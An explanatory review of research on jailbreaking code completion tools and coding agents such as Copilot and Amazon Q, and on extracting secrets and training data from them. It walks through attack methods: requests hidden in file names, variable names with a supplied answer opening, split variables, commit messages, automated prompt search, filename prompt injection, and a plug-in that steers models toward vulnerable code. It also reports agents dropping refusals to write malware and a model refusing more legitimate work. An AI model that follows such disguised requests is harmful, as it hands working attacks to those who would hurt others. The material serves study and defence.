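# Jailbreaking and training-data extraction in AI code completion tools

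## How does a code completion tool produce a suggestion, and what can be attacked?

A code completion tool is an editor feature that sends the code around a developer's cursor to a language model and shows the model's continuation. GitHub Copilot, from Microsoft's code-hosting subsidiary, is the best known, and Amazon sells a competitor called Amazon Q. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, shows the suggestion as what it calls ghost text, which is dimmed code at the cursor that the developer can accept, accept in part or type over.

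Researchers have tried two attacks on code completion tools. Jailbreaking gets the model to complete a request it should refuse, and extraction gets it to reproduce code, credentials or personal details from its training data. For both, the attacker only needs to type into an editor and read the suggestions, so this section starts with how the tool turns typed text into a suggestion.

### Tokens and gaps

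A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. For a sequence of tokens x₁ to xₙ the probabilities multiply:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The probabilities depend on the model's weights, typically billions of numbers. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training corpus, the collection of code and text the model trains on. Codex, an early model behind Copilot, was derived from OpenAI's GPT-3 and, according to GitHub (2023), was trained on billions of lines of public code.

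The model generates one likely token at a time, whether it is writing something new or reproducing a passage it has stored. It produces a conversion formula, a licence notice and somebody's password in the same way, and nothing in the output shows which text is new and which is reproduced.

Forward prediction suits a person who writes a file from top to bottom, which developers rarely do. Take a half-written file called `temperature.py`, with the cursor at the block:

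```python
def fahrenheit_to_celsius(f):
    ▮
    return round(celsius, 1)
```

A model that receives only the text before the cursor may well write its own `return` line, leaving the function with two. The line after the cursor shows that the missing code has to define `celsius`. Fill-in-the-middle means predicting the missing code from the text on both sides. Developers commonly train models for this by cutting files into three pieces and moving the middle piece to the end, with markers at the joins, so that the model can learn the task through ordinary next-token prediction. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler et al., 2025) writes the request as a prefix p and a suffix s; the model returns a completion c, and the finished file is p + c + s. Before Copilot adopted fill-in-the-middle, its prompts left out everything after the cursor (GitHub, 2023).

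### One file, four stages

*Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides a completion tool's work into four stages, and `temperature.py` can go through them in order.

The tool first collects context, meaning everything it sends to the model with a request. This includes the code on both sides of the gap, the file's name and pieces of other open files, such as a `weather_report.py` that calls the function. Microsoft Learn's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow* also lists file paths, the project's structure and its programming languages. Copilot collects generously because GitHub's engineers found that a very low threshold for including matches from neighbouring tabs gave the best suggestions. Using these tabs raised acceptance of suggestions by 5% in relative terms. Each of these sources gives an attacker another place to put text that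 will reach the model.

A code completion tool often makes a suggestion without sending a new request. According to VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025), the extension first checks whether the developer is typing what it has already suggested, then whether a stored suggestion fits, and then whether a request from the previous keystroke is still running and can be used. It builds a new prompt only if all three checks fail.

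In the second stage, the tool arranges the collected pieces into one input text, and a server between the editor and the model tests it. *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, Salva's guide for GitHub's customers, lists tests for toxic language, for relevance to programming and for attempts to trick the model into revealing how it works. `temperature.py` passes these tests. GitHub also places its own instructions around the developer's code. According to the *Application card*, GitHub's public description of the current product, these instructions tell the model to predict only code edits and to refuse requests that may breach GitHub's content policies.

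In the third stage, the model generates a completion for the gap in the file. A good completion here is `celsius = (f - 32) * 5 / 9`.

The tool then ranks candidate suggestions by confidence, corrects their indentation and decides whether to show one line or several. It also runs an output filter, which blocks or alters suggestions before the user sees them. Salva describes checks for toxic language, relevance, obvious bugs and common security holes, as well as a check that cuts a suggestion short at any unique identifier, such as an email address, IP address or hard-coded credential. An optional check strips out whitespace and discards any suggestion of more than about 150 characters that matches public code on GitHub.

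The 150-character length matters for extraction because a password or an access key is usually far shorter. The matching filter rightly ignores the 26-character temperature formula, but if a model suggests a password or key on its own, only the identifier check can block it. The newer *Application card* mentions safety filters in general terms but doesn't say whether that check still exists in the form Salva described.

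A code completion tool has to generate and check each suggestion while the developer is typing. Cheney reported an average response time of under 200 milliseconds in a 2024 conference talk, *How GitHub Copilot Serves 400 Million Completion Requests a Day*. A chat user will wait several seconds, but a code suggestion that arrives a second late may belong to a line the developer has already finished. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the time limit weakens the security checks on the output. They infer this from the design and give no timings for the checks, but GitHub's engineering choices are consistent with it. When GitHub developed a related feature, it rejected larger existing models as accurate but too slow, and it trimmed prompts to save time. It uses a large reasoning model to grade suggestions during training, when no developer is waiting. Running such a grader on every live suggestion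 would add a second model's delay to the first. Small classifiers and pattern matching fit the time limit more easily, but they are also easier to get around.

### What next edit suggestions add

Since February 2025, Copilot has also offered next edit suggestions, which propose a change somewhere other than the cursor. If the developer renames `f` to `fahrenheit` in the first line of the function, the tool can propose the same change further down. To do this, it needs information about the developer's recent actions as well as the file's contents.

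*Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang et al., 2026) analyzes the two editors whose code for this feature is open, VS Code with Copilot and Zed. Their context has six components: recently viewed code, the history of edits, the code structure around the cursor, definitions from other files, an outline of the current file, and active error messages. Just moving the cursor or selecting text can trigger a request. The edit history retains text that the developer typed and then undid.

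A secret can reach the model even if it isn't in the file on screen. Lyu and colleagues cite an incident with the editor Cursor in which a developer briefly opened a configuration file containing a secret key. The tool later suggested the key in plain text, even after the developer had put the file on an exclusion list. They then tested Zeta, the openly available model used in the editor Zed, on reconstructed requests, running ten scenarios of each kind ten times. Secrets from a recently viewed file appeared in 70% of the suggestions, and credentials that the user had typed and then undone appeared every time. These tests assumed no outside attacker, and the secrets came from the developer's own project. Since the request contained the secrets, the model could copy them without having memorised anything. Anyone who reports a leaked credential as training-data extraction first has to rule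 out that it came from the request.

The two kinds of suggestion have since become less distinct. VS Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (September 2026) announced a single model for completions, nearby edits and distant edits.

### Training a completion model

GitHub's *The road to better completions* (October 2025) gives the fullest description of how GitHub trains for completion at the cursor. It covers a model that preceded the unified inline suggestions model, which VS Code described in *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* on 1 December 2026.

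GitHub started with a base model already trained on a very large and varied corpus. It then trained the model further, a step it calls mid-training, on a curated set of nearly 10 million repositories (a repository is a project's files and their history) in more than 600 programming languages. The set included both public and internal code and had been deduplicated, meaning that repeated or near-identical items were removed.

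GitHub then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of the behaviour its developers want. GitHub needed this step because newer chat models are good at writing code on request but bad at filling a gap in existing code. They insert text at the wrong point, repeat what comes before the cursor or overwrite what comes after it.

The last step was reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rewards or penalises the model's suggestions. GitHub scored them on quality (valid code in the project's style), relevance to the surrounding file, and helpfulness. An early version scored well by padding completions with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for that.

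GitHub's post does not mention refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and none of the three scores measures harm. The base model may already have had such training, and a post about better completions has little reason to discuss it. Still, GitHub describes a long course of training to complete whatever is at the cursor. The *Application card* does describe refusal, but as part of the instructions GitHub sends with each request. It also lists jailbreaks among the risks GitHub tests for, but gives no scores.

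The phrase "public and internal code" also bears on a word that causes some confusion in this literature. Researchers warn that completion tools train on "proprietary" code, and a proprietary code corpus, meaning one that outsiders cannot inspect, can be any of three things:

- **A vendor's undisclosed selection of public code.** Cheng and colleagues use the word this way: they call Copilot's data proprietary while noting that GitHub takes it from public repositories. What leaks from such a corpus was once open to anyone, although its owner may since have deleted it.
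- **The vendor's internal code.** GitHub's mid-training corpus contained some. For next edit suggestions GitHub also recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers, because finished code does not show the steps by which people arrive at it.
- **A customer's private code.** A company may have a model fine-tuned on its own repositories, or a vendor may train on what users send. Salva's guide describes GitHub fine-tuning on individual subscribers' prompts unless they opted out, under a policy that GitHub has since changed.

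Evidence about one of these does not apply to the others. An outsider who obtains a string from a model trained on public code can at least search for it on GitHub. A leak of internal or private code does more harm, and only someone with access to the original code can confirm it.

### Jailbreaks, extraction and their neighbours

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its refusal training should prevent. Cheng and colleagues define the attacker's task as finding, for a harmful query Q, an input P such that an evaluator judges the tool's output for P to satisfy Q. P can look very different from Q. For example, it can be a source file that spreads the request over several parts of the context. Cheng and colleagues argue that this works because most safety training concerns requests in ordinary prose. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that the evaluator counts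 as successful, so readers need to know who or what the evaluator was to interpret it.

Extraction means obtaining memorised training data from a model's outputs. A training example is memorised when the model's weights store it in a way that allows it to be reproduced. Suppose a hundred copies of a hobby project in the training corpus all contain the line `db_password = "maple-teapot-41"`. Training makes those exact tokens more likely after the lines that precede them, so someone who later supplies a similar context may get the password as a suggestion. A suggestion of `"password123"` would not show memorisation, because a model can produce that without having stored any particular file.

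Three other attacks come up in the same discussions. They differ in who the attacker is and what the attacker can reach.

| Attack | Attacker | Access required | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The tool's own user | An ordinary account and control of the files in the editor | Whoever the harmful output is used against |
| Extraction | The tool's own user | An ordinary account and some idea of what the corpus contains | People and companies whose data is in the corpus |
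| Poisoning the training data | Someone who can plant or alter training examples | The corpus, before or during training | Later users of the model |
| Injecting instructions through files | The author of a file that a developer opens or imports | None to the tool; the file has to enter the developer's context | The developer |
| Inducing insecure code | For example, the maker of a malicious editor plug-in | The developer's requests on their way to the model | The developer and users of the finished software |

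An attacker can poison the training corpus by adding material to it, or try to extract material from it. Jenko and colleagues consider attackers typically unable to access the training process, and point out that nobody can poison a service that is already running. Hiding an instruction in a file requires no such access. This attack works because the model receives the developer's code and a stranger's text as one sequence of tokens, with no reliable way to separate them.

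Jenko and colleagues built an attack that induces insecure code. It adds a short comment to every request, out of the developer's sight, that makes the model favour vulnerable code where a safe alternative exists. They tested 16 types of weakness in five programming languages on several models, including the one behind Copilot. The share of vulnerable completions rose by around 50 percentage points, while on most models the code worked nearly as well as before. Developing the attack on one OpenAI model cost less than $10. They also wrote a plug-in that alters the Copilot extension on the developer's machine, but did not try it on real victims.

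Refusal training helps little here because the developer asks for an ordinary database query and gets one, and no single request contains anything a model should decline.

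## How were GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q led to complete harmful requests?

Cheng and colleagues took requests that a model should clearly refuse and rewrote each one to appear as part of a coding project. The most successful version of this attack worked in 99.4% of attempts on Copilot and 46.3% on Amazon Q.

### Four places to put a request

A harmless request is enough to show how the attacks work. Suppose someone wants Copilot to explain how to descale a kettle. This is unrelated to code, and according to Salva's guide, Copilot should not engage with such questions.

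An attacker can put a harmful question in the file name, which the tool sends to the model even if the file's contents never mention the subject of the question. The tool includes the name to describe the code, but the model may treat it as an instruction.

An attacker can also put the question in a second file in the same project, because the tool copies pieces of related files into the request. Anyone inspecting only the file being edited would find nothing odd.

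In the attack with the highest success rate, Cheng and colleagues turned a harmful question into a variable name and left the model to fill in the value. They also supplied the first few words of an answer, so the model had a half-written text to finish, which completion tools do routinely.

The most elaborate attack splits the request across several variables. One might hold the word "kettle" and another "descale", and code further down would combine them. A filter that reads line by line would miss the request because no single line contains it, but the model has to reassemble it before it can answer.

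None of the four attacks requires the attacker to know anything about the model's weights or to run a computer search for strange strings of characters that bypass its safeguards.

### How often the attacks worked

Cheng and colleagues tried 80 harmful queries in four categories, five times each, and GPT-4 judged whether the output satisfied the query. On Copilot, the variable-name attack succeeded in 99.4% of attempts, the file-name attack in 72.5%, and the second-file attack in 52.3%.

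Trying 80 queries five times each makes 400 attempts, which can't give a success rate of exactly 99.4%, because 397 successes would be 99.25% and 398 would be 99.5%. The published figure must involve some other rounding or count. The discrepancy is too small to matter for the finding, but it makes the decimal less reliable. The five attempts at each query also resemble one another, so the experiment is closer to a sample of 80 than of 400.

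Amazon Q's lower rate of 46.3% could reflect better safeguards, a model that was worse at following the request, or both. An attempt can fail because the model declines, because a filter removes the suggestion, or because the model writes irrelevant code. When the tool shows nothing, the user can't tell why. The rate is still high in absolute terms, and a user who failed once could try again.

When Cheng and colleagues removed the words that start an answer from the variable-name attack on Copilot, its success rate fell to 7.5%. Copilot's model, or the filters around it, stopped the other attempts, so writing the request as code was usually not enough. The attack usually also needed the start of an answer, which is easy to supply in a completion tool because the user can type any text before the cursor.

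Cheng and colleagues also ran the attacks in the programming language Go. Their discussion of this test doesn't quite match their figures, because the success rate of the variable-name attack on Copilot fell slightly from 99.4%, a rate that left almost no room for a rise. The drop was small enough to show that the attack works in more than one language.

### When a more elaborate attack does worse

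On weaker models, the split request did worse than the plain variable name, even though it hides more. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability, since a model that can't work out what the scattered pieces mean can't answer the question, even if its training would have allowed it to.

That explanation predicts that the split request should do relatively better on stronger models. Cheng and colleagues say it did, but in their own results it did worse than the variable name on GPT-4, which was not a weak model when they tested it. The explanation is plausible for a model that fails to follow the code. The results don't establish that disguising a request generally works better as models improve.

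A low attack success rate is poor evidence of safety, because a model may fail the split request because it doesn't understand it, and a later model may understand it and answer. A tester could check for this by putting the harmless kettle question in the same puzzle. If the model solves that version and declines the harmful one, it has shown some restraint, but failing both shows only that it couldn't follow the code.

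Cheng and colleagues found that code-based attacks also worked on general-purpose models, including the GPT models behind chat products. The vulnerability therefore probably didn't come only from how GitHub and Amazon had built their tools.

### What GPT-4 counted as a success

Every success rate in the study depends on GPT-4's judgment. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (Kumar and Maple, 2026), a later study of Copilot, used human evaluators because model judges can be unreliable, especially when an output mixes refusal, partial help and warnings. Completion tools add another difficulty because the judge must decide whether a fragment of text inside a code file answers the question.

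Errors of this kind would affect the absolute rates more than the comparisons. If GPT-4 counted too many responses as successful attacks, the true rate for the variable-name attack may be well below 99.4%, but general overcounting would not produce a gap as wide as the one between 99.4% and 7.5%. The judge could still have exaggerated that gap if it rated text that opens by seeming to agree to the request as more compliant than the same content without the opening. Having people rate a sample of only the newly generated text would settle this.

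Most of the successful outputs were harmful prose stored as the value of a variable, such as an explanation or a piece of abuse, rather than malicious programs. In effect, the attackers used the code editor as a chatbot with weaker refusals, and these answers can do about as much damage as the same answers from a chatbot. The 99.4% success rate on these 80 queries is little evidence of whether Copilot could have produced working malware, which has to run as well as read convincingly.

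A judge who assesses whether an answer satisfies the query may not check whether it is correct. For example, instructions for descaling a kettle can be fluent and complete but wrong about the vinegar.

### The filters in between

GitHub and Amazon both describe filters that should have stopped some of these outputs. According to Salva's guide, Copilot checks both the request and the response for content including hate speech, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Amazon says CodeWhisperer, the earlier name of Amazon Q's coding tool, filters out suggestions that contain toxic phrases or indicate bias.

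Outsiders can only infer how such filters work from which suggestions appear and which are cut short. Cheng and colleagues inferred that Copilot's filter depends on the characters "@" and ".", which fits Salva's statement that GitHub truncates responses containing email addresses. The actual rule is probably more specific, because ordinary Python expressions such as `@app.route` contain both characters, and cutting off every suggestion there would disrupt many web developers' work.

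The email rule matches strings with a recognisable format, which harmful prose lacks. A filter for toxic language can catch slurs and explicit terms, but dangerous instructions may consist entirely of polite, ordinary words. Salva's test for relevance to programming might have caught them, since an essay doesn't belong in a code file. But programs contain a lot of legitimate prose in comments, error messages and help pages, and a strict test would block that too. If the checks Salva describes were running when Cheng and colleagues did their work, the variable-name attack still got through nearly every time.

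GitHub currently instructs Copilot to produce only code edits. This would stop it from chatting about kettles in the editor, but would not by itself stop the attacks described here, because a variable whose value is a paragraph about kettles is a valid code edit.

### The models have changed since

Cheng and colleagues list the model behind Copilot as a fine-tuned version of Codex. This was probably copilot-codex, which GitHub based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. GitHub announced that model's retirement in *GPT-4o Copilot* (2025) on 27 March 2025, two weeks before the AAAI conference published Cheng and colleagues' 99.4% result.

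GitHub has replaced the model more than once since then. GitHub's *Copilot code completion now uses the GPT-4.1 Copilot model* (2025) announced the next change in August, and *GPT-4.1 Copilot code completion model* (2025) announced an October update meant to better infer a developer's intent from the surrounding code. The unified inline suggestions model arrived in 2026. The three notices from 2025 cover accuracy, relevance and speed, and none mentions harmful requests. Better inference of intent could help a model recognise a harmful request disguised across scattered code, but it could also help the model fulfil it.

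Amazon is also retiring Amazon Q Developer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, closed new sign-ups on 15 May 2026. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer IDE plugins end of support*, support for the editor plug-ins ends on 30 April 2027, and customers are to move to Kiro, a newer tool that also offers inline suggestions. The 46.3% figure for Amazon Q can't be assumed to apply to Kiro.

No published study appears to have repeated the four attacks on the current completion models. GitHub runs its own tests when the base model or the sources of training data change significantly. It gives the model inputs designed to draw out harmful output, compares the results with those of the model already in use, and has people review any that got worse. This can catch a decline, but a new model that is as weak against some attack as the current one would pass the comparison. GitHub also scores the responses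 with what it calls AI-assisted annotators, so the doubts about model judges apply here too.

### Copilot Chat in 2026

Kumar and Maple ran the closest later test, on Copilot Chat rather than inline code completion. Between April and June 2026, they tried 204 harmful prompts on four models that Copilot offered at the time: Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash. The prompts came from three public collections, including Hammurabi's Code, a set of harmful programming tasks.

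Researchers first tried three simple approaches: asking directly in the chat, having the model read the request from a data file, and telling it in a single step to repair some code by adding a harmful example. Each approach succeeded in 8 of 816 cases, about 1%. All the successes came from Hammurabi's Code, and half came from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Kumar and Maple's test doesn't show that newer models have fixed the vulnerabilities Cheng and colleagues found. Reading a request from a data file, as in the newer test, resembles the second-file attack, which worked on Copilot more than half the time. But Kumar and Maple never supplied any part of an answer. Without an opening, the variable-name attack of 2024 succeeded in only 7.5% of attempts, so the 1% rate in the newer test is a smaller improvement than it first appears. The newer models remain untested against a supplied opening, which was decisive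 in the older attack, and a chat window also works differently from a completion model.

Kumar and Maple then spread the request over a coding project that developed over several turns. They had Copilot build software for testing another model's resistance to jailbreaks, with the harmful prompts as test data, and pressed it for better scores. While improving the software, Copilot wrote answers to the same prompts into the code as examples. The weakness is that the model treats harmful text as one more component the project needs. The first harmful answers appeared after about six exchanges, and all four models eventually answered all 204 prompts.

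Two expert evaluators read all of these answers, counted only those that were specific, usable and responsive to the prompt, and agreed each time. This standard is much stricter than GPT-4's verdict alone, but the perfect agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because Kumar and Maple had already checked the answers and found all of them harmful. The workflow set therefore contained no failures for the evaluators to identify, and the exercise couldn't show how they would have judged a borderline case.

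The 816 answers were not independent. The testers added prompts in small batches, and once a model had answered one batch, they asked for the next in the same session. A model that has just written ten harmful examples is likely to write more. The result shows that safeguards can fail completely within a session on four recent models, but not how likely someone else's fresh attempt would be to succeed.

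### What GitHub counts as a vulnerability

Neither GitHub nor Amazon appears to have replied publicly to Cheng and colleagues, whose ethics statement doesn't mention informing the companies. Kumar and Maple did disclose their findings to the providers concerned.

Dark Reading reported a similar attack, in which researchers at the security company Apex got Copilot to produce malicious output by embedding a chat exchange in code. Apex considered this a vulnerability, but GitHub classed the results as "off-topic chat responses" and said it was continuing to improve its measures against harmful output.

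The rules of GitHub's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, reflect the same view. GitHub excludes off-topic chats and the security of suggested code from rewards, and it refers vulnerabilities in VS Code's inline suggestions to Microsoft, which owns that feature. This policy is defensible because a bounty programme exists to find ways across a security boundary, such as access to another customer's data, and a user who gets their own editor to write something rude hasn't crossed one. But it also gives outsiders who find new jailbreaks little financial reason to report them to GitHub.

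File names have since been found to allow attacks on developers themselves. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes how a project's creator can hide instructions in a file's name, which Copilot Chat may follow on the machine of a developer who opens the project. Tenable, a security company, first contacted GitHub about the problem in July 2025. The vendor declined to release a fix on the grounds that VS Code's Workspace Trust feature, which limits what can run in a folder the developer hasn't marked as trusted, should deal with it.

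## Can coding tools be made to write working malicious programs?

Cheng and colleagues mostly got harmful prose from Copilot, but a malicious program also has to do something to a computer. Published success rates for malicious code range from almost 0% to 100%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers counted as success.

Researchers could count four outcomes: the model does not refuse, it produces content that fits the harmful request, the code runs without an error, and the running code does the damage the attacker wanted.

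A model can agree to write a program without producing one that works. For example, a model asked for a script that renames holiday photographs by date may agree but return an empty function. It may return sensible renaming code that can't run because a bracket is missing. Or the script may run without an error but rename nothing because it looked in the wrong folder. None of the studies below measured actual damage, which would require a realistic victim system in a sealed laboratory.

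### Which models are willing?

Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025), in *Code Red!*, tested whether 70 models would answer harmful programming prompts without any jailbreak. They wrote 509 prompts, which they named Hammurabi's Code: 155 concern malware, 165 copyright infringement, and 189 other unfair or dangerous uses, such as biased code. A classifier sorted the responses into refusals, harmless information offered instead of an answer, answers with a warning, and plain answers.

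Most responses to the malware prompts were refusals or warnings, but a "warning" here is an answer with a caution attached, and the code below the caution may be complete. Models answered close to half of the requests for remote-access malware, which lets an intruder control someone else's computer. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that models may confuse it with the legitimate software that support staff use.

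The models differed a great deal. Developers deliberately trained some openly available models, such as the Dolphin series, on data without refusals, and these models rarely refused. Three models built for code were no safer or more harmful than the general ones. Larger models tended to give fewer plain harmful answers, but the correlation was only −0.27, so size accounts for about 7% of the variation.

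Al-Kaswan and colleagues left out models that cost more than $1.60 per million tokens to save money, so the results don't cover the most expensive models of the time. Their classifier agreed well with human labels (a kappa of about 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They did not run the generated code, so the study shows which models will attempt a malicious program but not whether those programs work.

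### Filling a gap in a malicious program

A completion tool usually receives existing code, which changes the results. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on three tasks: writing a program from a description, writing a function body, and filling in a missing block of code. The cases came from RMCBench, an earlier benchmark of malicious code.

The CodeJailbreaker attack hides the harmful purpose in a commit message, the note that developers attach to a saved change. The instruction to the model stays harmless. Ouyang and colleagues say the attack exploits refusal training that focuses more on openly harmful instructions than on the rest of the input.

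They report two rates. The "attack success rate" counts every response that isn't a refusal or irrelevant, and the stricter "malicious ratio" counts only code that matches the harmful description. The table gives the averages over the seven models.

| Task | Cases | Plain request: not refused | Plain request: code matches | CodeJailbreaker: not refused | CodeJailbreaker: code matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
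| Program from a description | 182 | 49% | 43% | 79% | 65% |
| Body of a function | 36 | 75% | 64% | 92% | 83% |
| Missing block | 64 | 96% | 75% | 98% | 79% |

For completion tools, plain requests matter more than the jailbreak. When the models were given a malicious program with only a block missing, they hardly ever refused, so a jailbreak had few refusals to overcome. CodeJailbreaker added two percentage points, and on one model, DeepSeek-V3, it did slightly worse than a plain request.

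The three tasks use different cases, so the table doesn't show the same request becoming easier as code is added. The code missing from a malicious program may also be ordinary, such as a loop over the files in a folder, and a model that fills it in has contributed little. Still, the fall in refusals is large and appears on all seven models.

The stricter count matters most for the two models built for code, CodeLlama-13B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B. It treats an empty function as a failure, while the first rate treats it as a success. When working from descriptions, these two models returned a total of 97 empty functions, compared with 16 from the other five models combined. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the code models have special protections, but these models were also much smaller than the others and may have been unable to write the program.

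DeepSeek-V3, one of the seven models under test, also judged whether the code matched. Ouyang and colleagues did not run any of the code, but they checked 91 of the verdicts by hand and agreed with 86. This supports the average scores, but gives somewhat less support to DeepSeek-V3's own score.

### How much of the code runs?

Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, did run it. Their benchmark, JAWS-Bench, tests coding agents, which are programs that let a language model plan, edit files and execute commands over many steps. They mainly used an open agent called OpenHands and gave it three starting points:

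- **An empty folder**, with a description of the malicious program, for which they reused RMCBench's 182 descriptions.
- **A single unfinished file**, for which they reused the 100 completion cases that Ouyang and colleagues also used.
- **A project of several files** with the body of one function missing, for which they made 180 new projects.

In the table below, each column counts only the cases that also passed the one before it.

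| Starting point | Agent complied | Output harmful | Code free of syntax errors | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty folder | 61% | 58% | 52% | 27% |
| Single file | 78% | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| Several files | 84% | 74% | 60% | 31% |

The averages for the empty folder include a seventh, small model that is missing from the other two rows. Leaving it out changes these averages by at most about four points.

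The agent complied more often when given a single file with a gap to fill than when given an empty folder, but it produced code that ran about six times as often in the empty folder. The low figure for the single file reflects trouble with editing much more than caution. In roughly half of the single-file runs, the agent failed at least once to find and replace the gap, and in about 11% it never succeeded. An agent with a better editing tool could score much higher without being any more willing to help.

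The averages also combine models with very different results. When the tools started with an empty folder, 42% of the requests to DeepSeek-R1 resulted in harmful code that ran, compared with 10% for OpenAI's o1. Wording also affected the results. GPT-4.1 produced harmful output for 15% of the descriptions that used openly malicious terms and for 49% of those that described the same kinds of behaviour in neutral language.

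"Ran without error" means that the program finished in an isolated container and reported no failure. This measure can overstate the danger, because a program can finish without doing what it was meant to do, just as a script for renaming photographs can finish without renaming any. It can also understate the danger, because a program that needs a network connection or a particular kind of victim machine may fail in a container but work elsewhere.

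Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the outputs for the earlier columns. Saha and colleagues compared its verdicts with their own on 100 outputs and found three disagreements, all on cases that one side had marked as unclear. They also checked 50 of the verdicts on whether code ran, and all 50 were right.

### Trying until something works

Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Casting a SPELL*, judged the content strictly but counted attempts leniently. Their program SPELL automatically assembles requests from a pool of about 853,000 sentences and learns from each response which sentences help. It relies only on the wording of the request. In Huang and colleagues' view, this works because defenders can block attack texts they already know but can't predict new combinations.

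SPELL was tested on 160 malicious programming tasks. A judge model scored each response from 0 (a complete refusal) to 4 (complete code that fully met the harmful request), and only a 4 counted as a success. SPELL succeeded on 83.75% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 Nano (the smallest version of GPT-4.1, reported as "GPT-4.1"), 68.12% with Qwen2.5-Coder and 19.38% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Huang and colleagues define SPELL's success rate as a share of attempts, but 83.75% is exactly 134 of the 160 tasks, and SPELL could take up to 500 steps on each task. A success on GPT-4.1 Nano took 124 steps on average. The chance that any single request would work was therefore far lower than 83.75%. The rates in JAWS-Bench, by contrast, come from one run per case.

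Much of SPELL's success came from repeated attempts. When Huang and colleagues chose the sentences at random, they still succeeded on 44% of the tasks across the three models, compared with 57% for SPELL. A set of fixed attack texts from earlier research beat SPELL on GPT-4.1 Nano, with 92%, but reached only 11% on Qwen2.5-Coder. Two other published jailbreaks scored 0% on every model. They might have scored higher under a looser definition of success, since Huang and colleagues also show a role-play jailbreak that drew an enthusiastic reply containing no code.

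The type of malware matters too. Of the 31 successes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate implies, 19 were adware, software that forces advertisements on a user. On the other 140 tasks the model gave way 12 times, or about 9%. (Elsewhere Huang and colleagues put its successes at 30 and not 31, a difference too small to matter here.)

The researchers didn't report running the programs to see what they did. They passed the successful ones to four malware scanners, which look for suspicious patterns in code, and at least one scanner flagged between 73% and 89% of them, depending on the model. Only four programs were flagged by all four scanners. The paper gives no rate of false alarms on harmless code, so the flags support the judge's verdict but don't prove that the malware works.

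Huang and colleagues also tried eight requests in the editor Cursor, one for each category of malware, and all eight produced malicious code. Because they had picked requests already known to work, the result shows that a successful attack can carry over from a bare model to a commercial editor, but not how often attacks on Cursor succeed.

### Why an agent's result doesn't settle what inline completion does

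The highest rate of unsafe answers in this literature comes from Copilot's agent interface. Kumar and Maple, of the Alan Turing Institute, found that all 816 answers given within a longer programming task were unsafe, compared with 8 of 816 in each baseline condition. Only 78 of their 204 prompts concerned programming, so at most 312 of the 816 answers responded to a programming request. The result is strong evidence about refusal and harmful content, but not about whether any of the code would run.

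Kumar and Maple caution that the result may not hold for other coding agents or for later versions of the same models. Inline completion tools differ from the agents they tested more than either of these does.

Inline completion should be worse than an agent at producing finished malware. An agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. Saha and colleagues allowed theirs up to 100 rounds. A completion model returns one fragment and gets no feedback on whether it works, so the user has to assemble the pieces, run them and find the faults.

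An agent also has more opportunities to abandon a refusal. Saha and colleagues gave the same models the openly malicious descriptions with and without the agent, and the agent raised the rate of harmful output by a factor of 1.6 on average. Their logs show that some models refused at first, then wrote the program as a "demo" when the agent software prompted them to continue. GPT-4.1's rate instead fell from 34% to 15% with the agent, partly because the model stopped to ask questions and nobody was there to answer. Inline completion has no loop that prompts the model to continue after a refusal, so agent results may overstate how often it would produce harmful code.

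Other differences, however, could make a completion tool less likely to refuse. There is no conversation in which to discuss a request, and the user can supply as much of the surrounding program as they like. Ouyang and colleagues' missing-block results suggest that models rarely refuse under those conditions. But their tests used written instructions, while an inline tool sends a fill-in-the-middle request to a model trained for that purpose and then filters the result.

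None of these studies measured how often an inline completion tool produces malware that runs. Judging from the evidence on both sides, inline completion most likely refuses less often than an agent but also produces less each time.

### Models from the second half of 2026

The models in these benchmarks date mostly from 2024 and 2025. For newer ones, the evidence comes largely from their developers.

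OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra, released in the autumn of 2026, significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long sequences of steps, where Copilot's agent failed in Kumar and Maple's study. In its safety overview, OpenAI also reports that when the model works as an agent, it handles harmful requests more safely, such as requests to commit fraud or plan violent attacks.

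Anthropic's results are more mixed. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that the model refused malicious requests to a coding agent about as reliably as other recent Claude models. But it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than they did, and it was more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't check.

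Stricter refusals can also block legitimate work. Claude Sonnet 5, from June, is a successor to Sonnet 4.6, one of the four models that Kumar and Maple tested. In cyber-related tests of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

One outside test measured more directly whether an attacker could get a finished program. SC Media reported in June that the company 10a Labs had spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware, which locks a victim's files for payment, using Claude Opus 4.8 with the safeguards built for Claude Fable, and had failed. A public bounty for jailbreaks drew about 100,000 attempts, which produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked only on particular, simpler tasks. These results are better than the older benchmarks would suggest, but they apply to a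 model combined with its safeguards, and Copilot's inline suggestions come from a different model with different filters.

### How much does this add for an attacker?

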